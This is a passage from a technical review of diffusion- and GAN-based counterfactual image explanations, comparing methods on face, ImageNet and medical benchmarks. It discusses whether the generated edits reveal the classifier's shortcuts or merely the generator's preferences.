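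### Comparisons on faces and ImageNet

The next table lists published results for the smile task on CelebA-HQ. Split FID compares counterfactuals made from one half of the images with real images from the other half, so a method gains less from leaving pixels unchanged. Face similarity compares a face-recognition network's features for the original image and its counterfactual, and 1 means identical.

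| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| TIME | 97.1% | 11.0 | 23.8 | 0.79 | 2.97 |
| LDCE with text prompts | Not reported | 13.6 | 25.8 | 0.76 | 2.44 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
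| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

From DiME to CLEAR, FID fell by a factor of eight, but split FID fell by only a third. Much of the apparent gain in realism therefore comes from leaving most of the photograph unchanged, which is desirable in a counterfactual. But the drop in FID doesn't show that the edited mouth looks eight times as realistic.

The differences among the last three methods are small. All three come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark, which took many of the older figures from earlier papers. CLEAR's comparison also leaves out FiRe, which had a lower FID on both smiles and age.

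The methods differ more clearly on ImageNet, because turning a sorrel horse into a zebra requires changing most of the animal. DiME flipped none of the predictions on this task, FastDiME flipped 14%, LDCE with text prompts 81%, MaskDiME 99.7% and CLEAR 99.9%. CLEAR had a better FID than MaskDiME (24.3 versus 32.5), but RCSB, a 2025 method that edits only a chosen region, had a much better FID of 8.0 and flipped 94.7% of predictions.

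On the street scenes that TIME handled badly, MaskDiME flipped every prediction, but ACE had a lower FID (1.02 versus 3.19). On chest X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, FiRe and MaskDiME both flipped every pacemaker prediction, with FIDs of 17.4 and 22.0 respectively.

Speeds can be compared only when measured on the same hardware and at the same image size. Zeid and Bender timed five methods on small face images using one high-end processor. SCE-LITE-HQ took 0.66 seconds per image, FastDiME 1.76, ACE 25, DiME 27 and SCE 32. SCE-LITE-HQ needed about 12 times as much graphics memory as FastDiME. In other tests, FiRe took 0.38 seconds per small face image, about a third of MaskDiME's time, and CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME on larger face images.

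### How many of the flips are adversarial?

Flip rates near 100% leave little room for improvement, but FiRe, MaskDiME and CLEAR count a flip whenever the examined classifier's prediction changes. Bender and colleagues also applied the transfer test described above. In each cell below, the first figure is the flip rate and the second is the share of those flips that transferred. For the third task, they added a copyright tag to the training photographs so that it correlated with smiling.

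| Method | Smile | Blond hair | Smile with copyright tag | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99% / 98% | 51% / 80% | 34% / 56% | 57% / 29% |
| DiME | 100% / 91% | 92% / 64% | 89% / 12% | 93% / 45% |
| FastDiME | 100% / 78% | 75% / 52% | 58% / 15% | 78% / 60% |
| SCE | 81% / 93% | 91% / 98% | 94% / 100% | 53% / 100% |

All four methods do reasonably well on the plain smile task, which most papers use. With the copyright tag, DiME still flipped 89% of the predictions, but only about one flip in eight transferred, so it found transferable counterfactuals for roughly 11% of the images. A high flip rate on smiles is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on a classifier that has learned a misleading cue.

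The test favours SCE because the imitation used for checking resembles the surrogate that SCE follows, but the retraining results support the same ranking. With the copyright tag, retraining on SCE's counterfactuals recovered 70% of the classifier's missing accuracy, compared with 38% for ACE, 8% for FastDiME and 3% for DiME. On tissue, the later SCE-LITE-HQ recovered 48%, about twice as much as SCE, even though fewer of its flips transferred.

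## What have the images revealed about particular classifiers?

A row of pictures that crosses a decision boundary suggests what a classifier responds to, but it proves little by itself. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that the change may reflect the classifier's boundary, what the generator has learned about realistic images, or an artefact of the search. The firmer findings therefore have other evidence behind them. Some researchers planted a flaw in the training data and checked that the pictures exposed it. Others found the same error in real photographs, or retrained the classifier to see whether the problem went away.

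### Reliance on an irrelevant attribute

Joshi and colleagues trained two ResNets to tell black hair from blond in CelebA photographs, and deliberately gave one a flaw. They trained the first on every face with either hair colour, and the second on only black-haired men and blond women, so that gender predicted hair colour perfectly in the second training set.

They then used the latent search of xGEMs to move each face across the hair-colour boundary, and counted the image as confounded if a separate gender classifier predicted a different gender for the final image than for the original photograph. This test would be unreliable if the gender classifier itself responded to hair colour. Its false-negative rate was at first 0.2% on black-haired faces and 1.8% on blond ones, so they recalibrated it until its error rates were the same for both colours.

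The predicted gender changed for 17% of images with the first classifier and 43% with the second.

| Original face | Gender changed, classifier trained on all faces | Gender changed, classifier trained on skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 46% | 77% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14% | 15% |
| Blond women | 5% | 50% |

The rate rose only in the two groups where the planted flaw should raise it. If a classifier treats "blond" as "female", a search can get a black-haired man across the boundary by making him look like a woman, and a blond woman across by making her look like a man. Black-haired women and blond men already have the gender that goes with the target colour, and their rates hardly moved. (One figure caption in the paper swaps the two classifiers, but the text and tables agree on the version given here.)

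The tests used the same generator and the same gender classifier for both classifiers, so neither explains the difference between the columns. They may explain part of the first column, where nearly half of the black-haired men changed gender even with the classifier trained on all faces. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the blond faces were men, so that classifier, and presumably the generator too, learned from data with few blond men.

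Ordinary testing also suggested a problem, because the first classifier was right 99.3% of the time and the second 91.6% on the same validation images. But the second could have scored well if the validation images had been skewed in the same way as the training images.

For *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), researchers trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lung, with an increasingly strong artificial link between the fluid and the view from which the X-ray was taken. They then generated versions of the X-rays with the view switched. The fluid prediction changed for 11% of images when there was no artificial link and for 47% with the strongest one. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it did not reveal this reliance on the view.

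The rate was well above zero in both experiments even without a planted flaw, so a single figure such as 17% can't show that a classifier is biased unless it is compared with the rate for another classifier examined in the same way. The X-ray test also requires someone to suspect beforehand that the view matters, because it switches a named attribute and doesn't search for a boundary.

### The shape of the transition

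The same hair-colour task gave Joshi and colleagues a way to compare networks with similar accuracy. They trained a ResNet and a smaller network with four convolutional layers, and for about 4,000 faces they recorded how the confidence in "black hair" changed along the path. To each record they fitted the curve

$$p(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d-d_0)}}$$

where $d$ is the distance in the image between the starting reconstruction and a later frame. The midpoint $d_0$ is the distance at which the confidence reaches 0.5, so it shows how much the picture has to change before the answer flips. The steepness $k$ shows how abruptly this happens. With $d_0=10$ and $k=0.8$, for example, the confidence goes from 0.12 to 0.88 between distances of 7.5 and 12.5. If the face starts with black hair, the confidence falls along the path and $k$ is negative.

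The two networks had different curves even when their overall accuracy was comparable. In the individual cases shown, the smaller network's prediction flipped after a smaller change to the image. The ResNet's curves were more uniform in steepness across faces. Both networks' curves had small midpoints for blond men, which Joshi and colleagues interpreted as low confidence about that group. This is plausible, given how few blond men were in the training data.

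Repeating the search at several stages of training showed that the curves became steeper as training went on. If a network doubles all its logits, the steepness $k$ doubles along the same path while the midpoint $d_0$ stays where it was. A steeper curve may therefore mean only that the network has become more confident, without any change in the features it uses. The midpoint isn't affected by this scaling, but it depends on the generator, because a generator that alters the background along with the hair adds to the distance. Comparing classifiers by their midpoints is therefore safest when the paths come from the same generator.

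The curves can show changes in the boundary that an accuracy score does not capture. Early in training, for example, the smaller network gave a blond person's face the wrong label with high confidence, and later it got the label right. As training continued, the midpoint for this face then shrank in both networks, which means that the boundary had moved closer to the face.

### Unexpected third classes

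On a path from a handwritten 5 to a 7, the classifier labelled some of the intermediate frames as 8s, but to Joshi and colleagues those frames already looked like 7s. On a path from 1 to 2, a slight smudge on the 1 was enough for the classifier to label it an 8. On a path from 7 to 6, the classifier labelled a picture that looked like a 0 as a 6.

A third class can be the classifier's top answer even when its probability is low. If 5 and 7 each have a probability of 0.33 and 8 has 0.34, the top answer is 8. A brief appearance at low confidence may mean only that three decision regions meet nearby. It is more worrying when the classifier gives the third class a high probability and people see a clear example of something else.

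These three paths are single examples, and the researchers themselves judged what the digits look like. Real handwriting from the test set could show fairly easily whether the classifier generally tends to read smudged 1s as 8s. If it does, it should make that mistake more often on smudged 1s than on clean ones. Joshi and colleagues don't report such a count, so the paths are better treated as leads.

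### Concepts collected from many paths

One path often changes several things at once. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, looked for changes that recur across a very large number of paths. Their method, CDCT, examines a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses:

1. A version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on skin lesions takes each of 23,868 training images towards each of the seven other diagnoses, guided by the classifier's gradients. The method fully denoises the image at each of ten steps and keeps the result, so the frames are finished pictures. Together with the originals, this gives about 1.86 million images.
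2. A VAE trained on these images learns to describe them with a list of latent numbers. The aim is for each number to control one kind of change.
3. For images from outside the target class, a program sets one latent number at a time to values between −3 and 3, decodes the picture and classifies it. It keeps the numbers that raise the target diagnosis's probability the most on average.

People then have to look at the pictures and name the change. In the table below, the success rate is the share of test images for which the change raised the probability of the diagnosis.

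| Change in the picture | Diagnosis favoured | Success rate | Evidence outside the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion and surrounding skin | Melanoma | 84% | Melanomas have the lowest average red value of the lesions measured |
| Dark corners | Melanoma | 73% | Earlier research had described this artefact in the same image collection |
| Redder lesion and skin | Nevus (a mole) | 84% | Photographs of nevi have the reddest surrounding skin |
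| Paler lesion and skin | Basal cell carcinoma | 80% | These lesions have the least saturated colour |
| White patch in the centre | Dermatofibroma | 65% | Dermatologists use a white, scar-like patch as a sign of this diagnosis |

The dark corners have nothing to do with the skin, and a photograph's overall colour may depend partly on the camera and the lighting. But a doctor would want the classifier to use the white patch.

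The outside evidence shows that the classifier could have learned these cues from its training data, and the success rates show that it responds to generated versions of them. Neither shows how much the cues affect its answers on real photographs. For the dark corners, this would be easy to test by painting them onto real photographs of moles and classifying the results.

The success rate is also lenient because it counts any increase in probability, however small, so a change with no systematic effect could still succeed about half the time. *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters with a follow-up method. The method encodes only the first and last picture of each path, takes the difference between the two codes and groups differences that point the same way. The average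 of each group becomes a direction that the method can add to the code of any new image.

One such direction adds white structures and irregular vessels, and shifts the classifier towards squamous cell carcinoma. Its success rate rose from 52% to 70% when the researchers increased the strength by a third, but the images became less realistic, with FID rising from 31 to 51. In another test, choosing the best of five directions for each image raised the probability of squamous cell carcinoma by only about 4 percentage points on average. For benign keratosis, the best of seven directions raised the probability of that diagnosis by 41 points, which is much stronger evidence that the classifier uses the features those directions change.

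Many of the directions also turned lesions pink or violet, regardless of the target diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues don't count colour alone as a concept because the tint may come from the generator, and they suggest testing this with greyscale images.

### Errors found by setting two classifiers against each other

A path between classes shows how one classifier separates them. To find out where two classifiers differ, one can instead search for a picture on which they disagree. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, start from a Stable Diffusion picture of class $y$ and change it to maximise

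$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that classifiers $f$ and $g$ give to that class. The search adjusts the starting noise and the text encodings at every denoising step, using gradients passed back through the whole run. The generator's weights stay fixed and nothing has to be trained for a new classifier.

The clearest result concerns CLIP used as a "zero-shot" classifier, which compares an image with the written class names and picks the closest match. Augustin and colleagues compared it with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The search produced waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge", and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table that it classified as "wooden spoon". It also produced the words "space bar" in front of a starry background, which CLIP classified as the keyboard key. In each case,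 CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name even though the object that the full name describes is absent. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer led to the same errors, so they don't depend on the choice of the second classifier.

The team then searched LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for real photographs of the same kind. They found many real examples of the bridge and spoon errors. The evidence for the other two was weaker. Some real photographs of waffles also misled the ConvNeXt, and few photographs fitted the "space bar" pattern. CLIP also classifies 7 of the 50 viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set (14%) as "steel arch bridge". The sample is small, but the photographs are real and were labelled before the search began.

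Augustin and colleagues also made counterfactual images from the misclassified viaducts to see what changes would lead CLIP to classify them correctly. The shape of the arch changed, and they conclude that CLIP separates the two classes by that shape. The error is confirmed, but this explanation of it is still a guess based on the images.

In another comparison, a robust vision transformer recognised images that an ordinary one didn't. These images had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces but kept the outlines of the objects. This result agrees with earlier studies, which found by other methods that robust networks rely more on shape.

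DiG-IN can also test a suspicion that came from real images. An earlier study found that certain features of water alone could make an ImageNet classifier predict "great white shark". Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to edit pictures of a fireboat and an alligator so as to strengthen the component of the classifier's activations associated with those features. The water's surface changed and the boat and alligator remained visible, but the classifier predicted "great white shark" even though no part of a shark had appeared.

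Thirty volunteers compared DiG-IN's counterfactual images with those of DVCE, the team's earlier method. Each rated up to 30 pairs without knowing which method had made which image. The researchers drew the pairs at random from cases in which both methods had reached a target probability of 0.8.

| Question | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Is the picture realistic? | 40% | 76% |
| Does it show meaningful features of the target class? | 64% | 81% |
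| Does it mainly change the object? | 74% | 89% |
| Which picture is better? | 18% | 60% |

In the remaining 22% of comparisons, the volunteers rated the two pictures equal. The study measured the quality of the pictures and didn't test whether anyone understood the classifier better.

The same team later made the check on real photographs part of the method. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) examines models that answer questions about images. For each of 380 kinds of object, it generates pictures for which the model answers "yes" when asked whether the object is visible, while a separate object detector does not detect it. It then searches a large web collection for photographs similar to each generated picture, keeps those that cause the same error, and searches for more like them to find out whether the error is systematic.

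For a model called PaliGemma, searching with optimised pictures found about 222,000 real images in 3,895 groups. In one group, the model wrongly detected a leopard in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may associate the two because "leopard beads" exist, though the beads in these photographs had no leopard pattern. A search from the same text prompts, without optimised pictures, found only 99,000 images in 1,892 groups. Searching with a picture instead of a sentence may account for part of this gain. The final evidence in both cases consists of real photographs, so the faithfulness of the generated pictures no longer matters much.

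### Shortcuts tested by retraining

If a classifier relies on a misleading cue, training it on pictures that break the link between that cue and the label should improve its answers on real images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) builds a procedure around this kind of retraining. The earlier tests of DiDAE and SCE used the same kind of retraining to measure gain. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

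A search that starts from a picture of a blond woman and aims for "not blond" may end at a blond man, which shows that the classifier links hair colour to gender. A person can act as the teacher who checks the pictures. They need to know what blond hair looks like but don't have to suspect gender in advance, which is an advantage over methods that need a label for the misleading attribute. The search starts again after each round of retraining.

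Bender and colleagues report that their method gave better results on five datasets than other ways of correcting such classifiers. Four of the datasets contain cues that the researchers planted or already knew about, such as the copyright tag on smiling faces or the traces of a particular hospital's scanner in tissue images. The fifth comes from an industrial task, counting follicles in rat ovaries to test whether chemicals are toxic.

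In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) audited four existing chest X-ray models in which nobody had deliberately planted shortcuts. They used text prompts to add one disease at a time to X-rays without any findings, then checked the predictions for all the other diseases. In all four models, predictions changed for diseases that the team hadn't added. In the foundation model Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

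Two radiologists first examined 800 edited X-rays. They judged 93% realistic and, for the six diseases used in the audit, found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. But an enlarged heart also appeared in at least 35% of the images made for each of the other diseases, and in 92% of those made for fluid in the lungs. A model that detects an enlarged heart in such an image may therefore be right. Increased predictions of medically unrelated diseases, such as a hernia after lung fluid is added, are much better evidence of a shortcut.

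Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays. Its AUC on real test images was 3% to 19% higher in two collections than that of a model trained only on real X-rays, and in external tests it was higher for five of six diseases. The new model's predictions were also much less affected by unrelated diseases. However, it overcorrected and tended to miss a second disease when one was already present, probably because each edited image had been given only one. The improvement on real X-rays supports the view that the original model relied on a shortcut, although the extra training images might also have helped for other reasons.

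### Findings that rest on the pictures alone

*PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that still reports medical devices after an image editor has removed them from a chest X-ray. Devices and fluid around the lung often occur together in the training data, so the classifier probably treats the fluid as a sign of a device. After retraining with edited images, it correctly reported no device. But the original classifier may have detected faint traces that the editor left behind, and the retrained one may have learned to recognise edited images. Testing both on real X-rays of patients with fluid but no device would help to distinguish these explanations.

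Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, examined a classifier that labels faces in CelebA as attractive or not. They found directions in StyleGAN2's latent space that change one feature, such as mouth shape, and leave the rest of the face mostly unchanged. They then followed the classifier's gradient along only those directions. The attractiveness score rose with lighter skin, a more pointed face, a smaller mouth, larger and darker eyes, and redder lips. Li and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned the preferences of the people who labelled the photographs.

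Changing one feature at a time avoids the mixed changes of the dog-breed sequences, but a successful edit to the mouth doesn't show that the mouth matters much, because a gradient search will raise the score along almost any set of directions. The direction in which the feature moved and how far the score rose for a given amount of change are more informative. Some edits also changed other parts of the face. One could test the finding about skin by comparing the classifier's scores for real photographs of the same people under lighter and darker exposure.

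The knee X-ray sequence is also in this group, as are several of DiG-IN's comparisons between a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. In one, the ConvNeXt labeled empty wine glasses "goblet" and the transformer labeled them "red wine". A few dozen photographs of empty wine glasses would be enough to check this difference.

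## Do the images show what the classifier uses or what the generator prefers?

Suppose a face turns from "not blond" to "blond" over ten frames and also looks more like a woman's by the end. The classifier may have responded to both changes or only to the hair. The more feminine appearance could have come from the classifier, the generator, the encoder, the distance measure or the optimiser, because the images depend on all of them.

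A small example shows how this happens. Let $h$ stand for hair colour and $m$ for apparent gender, and suppose that a generator with two latent numbers draws faces according to

$$h=z_1,\qquad m=0.8\,z_1+z_2$$

The first latent number changes both features, because most blond people in the training photographs were women. Classifier A's score is $h$, so it does not depend on gender. The gradient of this score with respect to the code is $(1,0)$, and adding it to the code changes the hair by 1 and the gender by 0.8. Classifier B's score is $m$, so it does not depend on hair. Its gradient is $(0.8,1)$, and adding that changes the hair by 0.8 and the gender by 1.64. Both sequences show a blonder, more feminine face, so someone who saw only A's sequence could easily conclude that A uses gender.

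A sequence can also leave out something the classifier uses. Suppose A responds to a faint skin texture as well as to hair, but the generator can't draw that texture. Neither latent number changes the texture, so the gradient is still $(1,0)$ and the pictures are the same as before, however much weight A gives to the texture.

For each unit of change in hair, gender changes by 0.8 on A's path and by about 2 on B's.

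In the hair-colour experiment of Joshi and colleagues, a separate gender classifier changed its answer for 17% of faces when the hair-colour classifier had no imposed bias, and for 43% when it did. A generator like this one could produce the 17% even if the hair-colour classifier ignored gender. Comparing the two figures is therefore more informative than either alone, but the 26-point difference doesn't measure the size of the bias. The generator may bring many faces close to the gender classifier's threshold, where a small further change caused by the hair-colour classifier is enough to change the answer.

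### Training the generator with the classifier

A generator is less likely to leave out what a classifier responds to if its training includes that classifier. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, built a GAN of this kind for classifiers with two classes. Its generator takes an encoded image and a requested change $\delta$ in the classifier's probability. With steps of 0.1, for example, a face with a probability of 0.25 and a request of +0.4 should come back with a probability of about 0.65. The training loss has three aims:

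- The pictures should look real to a discriminator.
- The classifier's output for the new picture should match $f(x)+\delta$.
- A request for no change should return the source, and so should a change followed by its reverse.

Training needs the classifier's probabilities and gradients. After training, the user can vary $\delta$ to get frames at equal steps of probability without a search. The corresponding steps in the classifier's logits are unequal. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes about twice as large a change in the margin between the classes' logits as going from 0.5 to 0.6, so the picture may change more between later frames for that reason alone.

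*Explaining the black-box smoothly*, by Singla, Eslami and colleagues, applied progressive exaggeration to chest X-rays, with a version meant to preserve rare but clinically important details. However, *DISSECT* (2021) points out that progressive exaggeration finds only one way to change the classifier's answer for each image. If hair and gender change together along that path, moving further along it won't separate them.

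Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, wanted to change one attribute at a time. Their system, StylEx, trains a StyleGAN2 together with an encoder. The generator receives the encoded photograph and the classifier's output for it, and has to redraw the photograph. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic or inaccurate pictures, the loss includes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

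This term grows as the classifier's probabilities for the redrawn picture, $C(x')$, move away from those for the original, $C(x)$. Training therefore penalises a reconstruction that loses a detail the classifier uses. With a fixed generator, the user can only detect such a loss afterwards.

To find the attributes, a program moves each of StyleGAN2's style coordinates up and down and classifies the resulting pictures. Each coordinate is a number that controls a single channel in one of the generator's layers. The program keeps the coordinate that raises the target class's logit most on average, sets aside the images for which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

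Lang and colleagues ran the same search on a standard StyleGAN2, so the comparison isolates the effect of training with the classifier. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose class flipped after changes to at most ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Standard StyleGAN2 | Trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
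| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinas with or without diabetic macular oedema | 0% | 100% |

The standard generator already drew the features that the face classifiers use, but it drew only healthy retinas, so searching its latent space could not have shown which features the retina classifier uses. This is the clearest case in the literature of a generator that can't draw the relevant feature. It also shows that this problem is most likely when the evidence is small and local, as it often is in medicine.

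In a user study, people watched two animations of one attribute and then had to pick the same attribute from another pair. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. For the coordinate that most affected perceived age, everyone who described it used the word "glasses". The study shows that the attributes are easy to recognise, but only the change in the classifier's output is evidence that it uses glasses.

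Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, adapted StylEx to chest X-rays and trained it separately for three conditions. They searched eight main directions of variation instead of 3,040 single coordinates, which cut the search from 12 hours to 5 minutes and still flipped the classifier's decision on 91% to 95% of the images. But this lost much of the separation between attributes. Radiologists examined ten X-rays moved along the three strongest directions for each condition and found that a single direction often added several signs of disease.

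In one X-ray, the edit towards an enlarged heart added a pacemaker. Atad and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. It may well have, but the generator learned from the same hospital images and could have picked up the association too. Adding only a pacemaker to a normal X-ray and classifying the result would help show whether the classifier uses pacemakers.

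### What joint training leaves unsolved

Joint training requires a new generator for every classifier. If two classifiers' pictures differ, the cause may be the classifiers or the separate training runs, so a comparison like the one between 17% and 43% becomes much weaker evidence about how the classifiers differ.

The generator can also learn to change the classifier's output with a faint pattern that people can't see, since this lowers the classifier's part of the loss as well as a visible change does. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Looking in the Mirror*, with a method that uses the classifier's own feature layers as the encoder and trains a generator to turn those features back into images. When they penalised pixel distance from the source, the generator flipped the class with imperceptible noise. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between images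 roughly proportional to distances between their features.

Dropping the penalty on distance from the source image altogether causes a different problem, because the generator is then free to alter anything the classifier ignores. The classifier's part of the loss discourages only changes that affect its output in the wrong way. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, trained a GAN with a fixed classifier on handwritten digits in random colours. Without the penalty, a digit could come out in a different colour, although the colour has nothing to do with the digit.

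Joint training therefore helps most with features that a standard generator leaves out, and much less with features that change together in the data. If the generator has learned that blond hair and a feminine face go together, joint training with a classifier that ignores gender does not teach it to separate them.

### Plausible but unfaithful

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues argue that a generator can make a bad classifier look sensible. They trained a simple network on MNIST and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The classifier was very confident that all three results were 7s. One was almost indistinguishable from the 9, and another looked like an adversarial example. Only the one from REVISE, which searches a VAE's latent space, looked much like a 7. Because all three reached the target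 class, we can't use that to decide which best represents the classifier.

They define a counterfactual as plausible if it could have come from $p(x\mid y')$, the true distribution of images in the target class. It is faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x\mid y')$, the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. To sample from $p_\theta(x\mid y')$, they start with a random input and repeatedly adjust it to raise the target class's logit, adding a little noise at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance between a counterfactual and these samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

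Their method, ECCCo, does not need a generator. It adds two penalties to the usual search, one for a low target logit and one for predictions that remain uncertain. The table compares it with REVISE and with the search by Wachter and colleagues, which changes the input directly. Lower figures are better, and they are comparable only within a cell.

| Data and classifier | Unfaithfulness, ECCCo / REVISE / direct | Implausibility, ECCCo / REVISE / direct |
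|---|---|---|
| Housing records, ordinary networks | 3.69 / 3.96 / 4.04 | 1.94 / 0.58 / 1.13 |
| Housing records, networks that also learn to generate data | 1.40 / 1.39 / 1.71 | 0.69 / 0.59 / 0.99 |
| MNIST, simple network | 0.243 / 0.248 / 0.247 | 0.420 / 0.301 / 0.344 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.248 / 0.248 / 0.249 | 0.387 / 0.301 / 0.335 |

The housing results support the argument. For the ordinary networks, REVISE was by far the most plausible method but hardly more faithful than the direct search. When the classifier had learned what the data look like, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo. So a generator hides a classifier's faults most when the classifier has learned the data badly. The evidence from images is much weaker, because the unfaithfulness scores on MNIST differ by at most 0.005.

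For an ordinary classifier, the definition also depends partly on a quantity that training doesn't fix and that has no effect on the classifier's answers. The definition takes $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ to be proportional to $e^{o_y(x)}$, where $o_y$ is the logit for class $y$. Adding the same quantity $a(x)$ to every logit changes $p_\theta$ but leaves all the class probabilities the same. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every possible image can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

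The score also depends only on the final picture, so it doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense of showing which change the classifier responds to. If the hair and the lipstick both changed, we can't tell from the score which of them flipped the answer. Because the sampling needs gradients, someone who can only query the classifier can't use this measure.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

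*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, from September 2026, proposes leaving out the generator for medical images, on the grounds that a second black box shouldn't explain the first. Its method starts from a scan that the classifier calls healthy and proceeds as follows:

1. In advance, a program called ReX masks parts of each scan that the classifier calls diseased, and finds a small set of pixels that is enough to keep that answer.
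2. The method picks the diseased scan closest to the healthy one and lists the brightness values of its important pixels.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of those pixels, and moves the values inside it towards the values in the list.
4. After each move, it queries the classifier. If the answer doesn't change, it makes larger moves and then tries a larger rectangle.
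5. Once the answer changes, it smooths the edges of the patch.

The procedure is deterministic, needs only the classifier's labels, and lets a doctor choose where to place the patch. On 560 brain scans, the better of its two versions flipped the classifier's answer for 85% within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. On 277 skin photographs, it flipped 67% within 0.48. At larger distances, a GAN and a diffusion model flipped more of the skin photographs, but often by replacing much of the picture.

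The GAN's images are a good example of the objection to generators. The scans it transformed resembled one another far more than the originals did, as if it had learned to produce the same classifier-approved image for every patient. This may be weaker evidence about good generators, since the researchers trained both models with default settings on fairly small datasets.

A patch can be as bright as a tumour without having a tumour's shape, because the list of brightness values doesn't record how the pixels were arranged. If the patch flips the answer, the classifier is responding to it, but the cause could be the brightness, the outline of the patch or something adversarial. The researchers accept unrealistic changes because they want to audit the classifier, not simulate disease. The algorithm as printed doesn't query the classifier again after smoothing, which a user should do. No one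 has yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

This approach removes the generator's influence, but the result still depends on the choice of reference scans, distance measure and patch shape.

### Convincing changes without a classifier

A method by He and Gori from August 2026 leaves out the classifier instead. It is trained on two groups of images, such as healthy brains and brains with tumours. A network learns to split each StyleGAN2 code into a common part $c$ and a part $s$ specific to the group, so that $c+s$ gives back the original code. Two further networks are trained to predict the group or $s$ from $c$ alone, and the training adjusts the split until they no longer can. Combining one patient's $c$ with another's $s$ then adds or removes a tumour.

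Adding a tumour with the method changed a separately trained classifier's prediction for 95.3% of scans, and removing one changed it for 91.4%. DiME, which follows a classifier's gradients, reached 94.7% and 74.1% in the same comparison. When He and Gori moved gradually from one specific part to the other, the classifier's probability also changed smoothly.

These pictures flip the classifier's decision, look realistic and form a smooth sequence, but the changes were chosen without using any classifier. A sequence can therefore have all three properties without containing any information about how one classifier differs from another. A classifier that responds to a tumour's brightness and one that responds to its outline would get exactly the same pictures.

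He and Gori consider it an advantage that their method doesn't depend on a classifier, because a classifier's biases can't distort the edits. That helps someone studying the disease, but someone auditing a classifier wants to see those biases. For an audit, the method is more useful as a control. If a classifier-guided sequence shows the same changes as the classifier-free one, those changes may reflect only how the two groups differ. Changes that appear only in the guided sequence are more likely to show what the classifier uses. He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data don't determine a unique split into common and specific parts, so even the control depends partly on how the network was set up.

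### Tests of faithfulness

**Changing one feature and querying the classifier again** is the most direct test of whether that feature matters. Bender and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. One component of the image embedding, "tracks", produced 40 confirmed flips. The pictures showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. After one round of retraining against this shortcut, the classifier's average accuracy across the combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is modest, but it independently supports what the pictures suggested.

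A flip in this test shows that the change is enough to alter the classifier's decision on that picture, provided nothing else changed with it, but not that the feature is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, one can restore the feature's original value in the finished counterfactual and query the classifier again. If a blond face is still classified as "blond" with its original make-up restored, the make-up change wasn't needed. Testing features one at a time can also miss those that work only together. For cats and dogs, StylEx flipped 25% of images with ten attributes and 94% with forty.

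When several classifiers score the same path of images, any differences between their probability curves must come from the classifiers. In the LeapFactual experiment on galaxies, for example, the ordinary counterfactuals must contain something that affects the weak and the strong classifier differently, although the test doesn't identify it. If the curves are similar, the classifiers may still differ in ways that this path doesn't show.

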